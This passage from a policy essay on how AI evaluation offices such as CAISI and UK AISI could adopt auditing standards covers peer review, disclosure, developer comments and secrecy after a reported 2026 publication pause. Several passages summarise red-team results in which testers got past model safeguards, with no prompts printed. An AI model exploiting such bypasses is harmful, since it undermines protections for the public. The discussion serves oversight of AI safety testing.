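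On the other hand, much of what peer reviewers examine changes slowly. An office that lets managers soften findings or doesn't record conflicts of interest this year will probably do the same next year, whatever models it tests. A full review every six months would also be a heavy burden for an office of about 30 people, and would leave it little time to show that its fixes had worked.

Three years is a reasonable interval between full reviews of the office's system, but outsiders should look at its testing sooner. The Yellow Book sets only a minimum frequency, so the office could keep the full review and have part of the same team examine two recent evaluations every quarter. The team would see 24 evaluations over three years, and its first comments would arrive while testers were still using the methods it had reviewed. Reviewers should judge each evaluation by what testers could reasonably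 have known at the time, but tell the office at once if newer methods cast doubt on a result that people still rely on.

Some events should also prompt an early review, such as the sudden removal of the office's head, a second laboratory's failure to reproduce an important result, or a staff complaint that someone changed their findings. The agreement with the reviewers should list these events and let the reviewers decide whether one has occurred. Otherwise an office in trouble could ask for more time, as the Defense Contract Audit Agency did in 2009.

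## Reporting results and deciding what to withhold

Peer reviewers who compare testers' drafts with the published report can see whether a manager softened a finding. They can't make that comparison if the office publishes nothing. In June 2026, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing reports on the models it tested. The Yellow Book lets auditors withhold sensitive details, but it treats publication as normal and usually requires auditors to tell readers that something is missing.

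### What an audit report has to contain

In a performance audit report, auditors explain what question they asked, what they examined, how they gathered their evidence and what they found. They also state the limits of the work, including any refusal to give them records. If they relied on a sample, they explain how they chose it and whether the results apply beyond it. They also have to put findings in proportion, so an AI office would write that a filter failed in 14 of 60 attempts, not that it often failed.

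Auditors then state whether they followed the standards. GAO's *Reporting Auditors’ Compliance with GAGAS* gives the usual wording, in which they declare that their evidence is sufficient and appropriate and gives a reasonable basis for their findings. Auditors who didn't meet a requirement must instead either name it as an exception or say that they did not carry out the audit under the standards. They also explain why they didn't meet it and how this may have affected the result. GAO does not list these rules among its main changes in 2024.

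Suppose a developer gives an AI office an early version of a model, then trains it for two more weeks before release. The office could report that it followed the standards except that it couldn't test the released version, which may be more capable. If the developer also chose the tasks and kept the logs, the office should instead report that it didn't meet the standards. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI has to follow an auditing standard, so readers can't expect such a statement in their reports.

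The statement must also disclose when an office's place in government limits its independence. An office that passes only the independence test for internal auditors must say so. If CAISI evaluated a Commerce Department AI assistant, readers would learn from this disclosure that the secretary was in charge of both the assistant and the testers.

### Letting the developer comment without giving it a veto

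Before publishing a report, auditors must ask the audited party for its views and include them. Under GAO's *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials*, they can print written comments in full or summarise them. If the comments are oral, the auditors summarise them and ask the officials to check the summary.

Evaluators can also let private companies comment on draft findings. According to govcwiki's *DCAA Audit Reports*, a copy of the Defense Contract Audit Agency's guidance, auditors should show a contractor a draft with their findings because the contractor's comments help make the report fair, complete and objective. CAISI included Z.ai's own claims in its report on GLM-5.2, but claims a company made before the findings do not replace its response to them.

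Auditors have to check any objection to a finding against the evidence. If the evidence supports the objection, they change the report. Otherwise they keep the finding and explain why they disagree. If no comments arrive within a reasonable time, they can publish the report and say that they received none.

Suppose the developer of the filter that failed in 14 of 60 attempts sends three comments. It points out that three of the successful attacks ran against an outdated version of the filter. The testers confirm this in the logs, remove those attempts, and report 11 failures in 57. The developer also asks the office not to print a prompt that still gets past the filter, and the office moves the prompt to a restricted annex. Finally, the developer wants the word "weak" removed because it will alarm customers, but the testers keep the word and print the objection.

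The developer would have a veto if the office needed its consent to publish, or if managers changed a conclusion just because the developer objected. The contract auditors' managers made that kind of change when they replaced "inadequate" with "adequate" without new evidence. A developer could also block an embarrassing result by claiming that it is commercially sensitive. GAO's *Agency Protocols* (2018) separates commenting on a draft from reviewing it for classified or sensitive information. An AI office's access agreement could do the same, give the developer five days for both, and leave the final decision on each request to the office.

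### What auditors may leave out

Under GAO's *Report Distribution*, auditors publish their reports unless a law, a regulation or the terms of the engagement limit who can receive them, and they must document any limit. The exception for terms of engagement could be large for an AI office, because an access agreement that let a developer block publication might be enough to keep a report secret. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

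GAO's *Reporting Confidential or Sensitive Information* sets out how auditors should handle material that they can't print.

1. They tell readers that they have left something out and why. A general description is enough, and they needn't mention material that the report's questions didn't require.
2. They check whether the omission could mislead readers or hide wrongdoing. If it could, they reword the report.
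3. They can put the missing material in a separate classified or limited-use report. A classified version goes only to people with legal authority to receive it, and a limited-use version goes to those who have to act on the recommendations.

The second step keeps accurate numbers from misleading people. Suppose a model refused 95 of 100 dangerous requests, and all five failures concerned nerve agents. A public report that gave only the 95% would make the safeguard look better than it is. The office could withhold the five requests but say that every failure concerned one especially dangerous subject.

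GAO has also published a list of reports that it can't release in full. GAO's *Restricted Reports* includes 2019 reports on the tax service's computer security and the national security risks of foreign property deals. *GAO opens up about secret reports*, an article from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that even a title is useful, because a federal worker who learns of a report on weaknesses in the retirement savings scheme can ask a member of Congress about it. The list also shows which reports have stayed secret, including a 1979 report on laser-guided weapons that R Street found was still unavailable.

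### Findings that can't wait for a report

An inspector general who discovers a particularly serious or flagrant problem in an agency's programmes must tell the agency's head immediately. The head must send the inspector general's report to Congress within seven days and can attach comments. In October 2019, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency used this procedure to complain that the administrator's chief of staff was refusing to cooperate, and the administrator had to pass the complaint to Congress.

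CAISI has no such duty. The Commerce Department's inspector general could send a seven-day letter about how the centre is run, but not about a company's dangerous model, because that isn't a fault in the department's programmes. Congress could write a similar rule for testers, under which the secretary could comment on a finding but not withhold it. If testers discovered on day 12 of a 30-day test that a model could attack a power station's controls, the committees would know by day 19, before the developer was due to give the model to other partners.

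### Executive Order 14409 and the June instruction

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a classified process for assessing AI models' hacking abilities. Officials are to share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the text in the Federal Register doesn't require anyone to report the results to Congress or the public. The day after the signing, the law firm King & Spalding observed in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) that at least part of the evaluation would take place outside public view.

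On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the story, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. At the time, officials were growing more worried that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies.

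Security may not have been the only reason. According to the same account, officials were fighting over who should review the most powerful models, and some thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the Journal that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 26 June. Budd accepted the security concerns and praised the NSA's expertise, but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers. The headline of his office's press release was stronger, calling for the centre to "resume" publishing. Neither document independently confirms the halt, because the letter cites the Journal's story.

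Budd also understood the order to let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. The order assigns "such a determination" to the director right after a sentence that mentions both the threshold for covered models and the sharing of assessments. The phrase more naturally refers to the threshold, because the earlier sentence uses "determine" only for that. If Budd is right, though, the head of an intelligence agency decides what outside researchers can see.

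The order also called for officials to finish a framework for voluntary model reviews by 1 August. The news site Semafor reported on 4 August that they had met the deadline and would brief companies that day, but the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Companies not invited to the briefing might therefore have to decide whether to take part without knowing the terms.

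The framework was still secret in mid-September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government handed over 132 pages. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces samples, which are almost entirely greyed out. They show very little beyond the fact that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel said that keeping the terms and criteria among a few powerful people invited corruption, as well as mistakes that others could have caught.

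### Whether the centre really stopped publishing

NIST lists several publications from the centre since the June instruction, although the Associated Press wrote on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research. According to CAISI (2026), staff finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released the results on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after the model's release, and updated it in August. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September. In October the centre published guidance on handling incidents, followed by a draft on uplift studies, which NIST announced on 24 November.

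So the Associated Press's statement was too broad. All three evaluations were of Chinese models, with American models included only for comparison, and the later documents were about methods. The simplest explanation is that officials imposed a general pause in June and by mid-July had begun to allow reports on Chinese models, while still restricting other results. In August, after two assessments of Chinese models had come out, lawmakers were still asking why the reports had stopped, which suggests that they meant other reports.

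This explanation isn't certain, because the centre's public evaluations in the year before the pause were also of Chinese models, such as Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. The absence of reports on American models since June therefore doesn't prove that anyone blocked one. The centre may have planned such a report and then dropped it, or never planned one. Nobody in the administration has publicly explained which reports the instruction covered or whether it is still in force.

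The centre used to publish more about American models, including joint reports with UK AISI in late 2024. So an evaluator can report publicly on a closed American model without including instructions for misusing it, at least when the developer cooperates.

### What UK AISI publishes

UK AISI said in February 2024 that it would publish selected results but leave out commercial and national security information. It also said it would keep details of its methods confidential so that nobody could manipulate the tests. That May it published results for five models identified only by colours. Readers could see the range of abilities and how easily testers got past the safeguards, but a buyer couldn't tell which model to avoid.

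The AI Security Institute now names models when it compares them. In its trends report, it published its first public analysis of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at hacking. It also disclosed that its internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months. Publishing late can protect sensitive work while still letting outsiders see a trend, but in this case they learned of the earlier gap only after it had narrowed to four to seven months.

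Developers get more detail than the public, as OpenAI did when the institute tested its safeguards. The institute also advises ministers and security officials in private, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much of its work is shared only with them.

The secretary of state in charge of the institute can ultimately decide what it publishes. No statute requires the institute to report its findings or protects a director who publishes findings that ministers dislike. Anyone can request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, but the exemptions for national security and commercial interests would cover much of what the institute holds. The British institute therefore publishes at ministers' discretion, and a new minister could stop it from publishing as suddenly as the White House reportedly stopped CAISI.

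### When publication helps attackers

Some information is more dangerous to publish than other information. A prompt that defeats a filter is immediately useful to criminals, so the office should withhold it until the developer has fixed the fault. The office should also keep its test questions secret. Publishing the exact threshold for extra scrutiny carries a risk too, because a developer could try to keep a model just below it.

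Scores are usually less dangerous. A criminal can't use an unreleased closed model, though a high score might encourage someone to steal it. A score could also draw criminals to an open-weight model, but they can download and test it themselves, and network defenders need to know what it can do. For example, the report on Kimi K3's simulated attack says that the network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route in, which doesn't tell a reader how to carry out a real attack.

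Publication also lets other people check the work. Readers could compare the two scores for GLM-5.2 on the same exploit-writing test only because both reports were public. Twelve days after CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so a buyer would want results from a tester that doesn't sell either model. If the government keeps its results on American models secret, buyers must rely much more on what developers publish about themselves and each other.

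Security is a good reason to delay a report on a closed model until its developer has fixed the flaws, but not to withhold it permanently. The reported reason for the pause was also temporary, and the framework officials were working on was finished by 1 August.

### A public summary and a full report for a few readers

An office can withhold dangerous details without keeping the whole evaluation secret. It can publish a summary and give the full report to a legislative committee or to outside reviewers with security clearances. It can give the developer the information needed to fix problems, but not the test questions it will reuse.

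| Part of the evaluation | Public | Developer | Committee or cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusions, scores, number of trials and uncertainty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Version tested and limits on access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's objections | Yes, without sensitive details | Yes | Yes |
| Prompts that get past a safeguard | Only after a fix, if it is then safe | Yes | Yes |
| Secret test questions | No | No | Yes, if they need them to check the result |
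| Testers' first draft and later changes | No | No | Yes |

A public summary can be true but too vague to inform readers. Suppose a model gives sound advice on 18 of 40 questions about producing a toxin, and its predecessor did so on nine. If officials wrote only that the model "shows some improvement" and that they had briefed the appropriate people, nobody outside could tell that the score had doubled. The testers should write both the full report and the summary, and a reviewer with security clearance should publicly confirm that their conclusions match.

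The secret version also needs readers who will act on it. Legislators are busy, have few technical staff and can't discuss classified findings in public. A committee led by the president's party may not want to challenge the White House. Outside reviewers know more about the tests, but the executive branch issues their clearances and could withdraw them. Sending the full report to GAO and to the leaders of both parties on the relevant committees would make it harder for any one official to suppress it.

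Britain has a partial model in its Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members come from both Houses of Parliament and can read secret material. The prime minister can remove sensitive passages from the committee's reports, but the committee must state in each report whether anything was removed, and it marks the gaps with asterisks. Parliament could give the committee access to UK AISI's classified evaluations. Because the prime minister nominates the committee's members and has a say in what it publishes, the committee would be a weaker check on the prime minister than on other ministers.

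Secrecy should also have an end date. The office could review each withheld passage when the developer fixes the fault or after 90 days, whichever comes first, and give a written reason for keeping it secret any longer. It could probably release most scores eventually, but would never release some material, such as instructions for making a pathogen.

The easiest improvement would be for the office to keep a public list, like GAO's, with the title and date of every evaluation it has completed but not published. It could wait to list an evaluation of an unreleased model until the day the model goes on sale, to keep the developer's plans private until then. If CAISI had kept such a list in 2026, Budd and the reporters could have seen whether it had finished any reports on American models that the White House could have held back.
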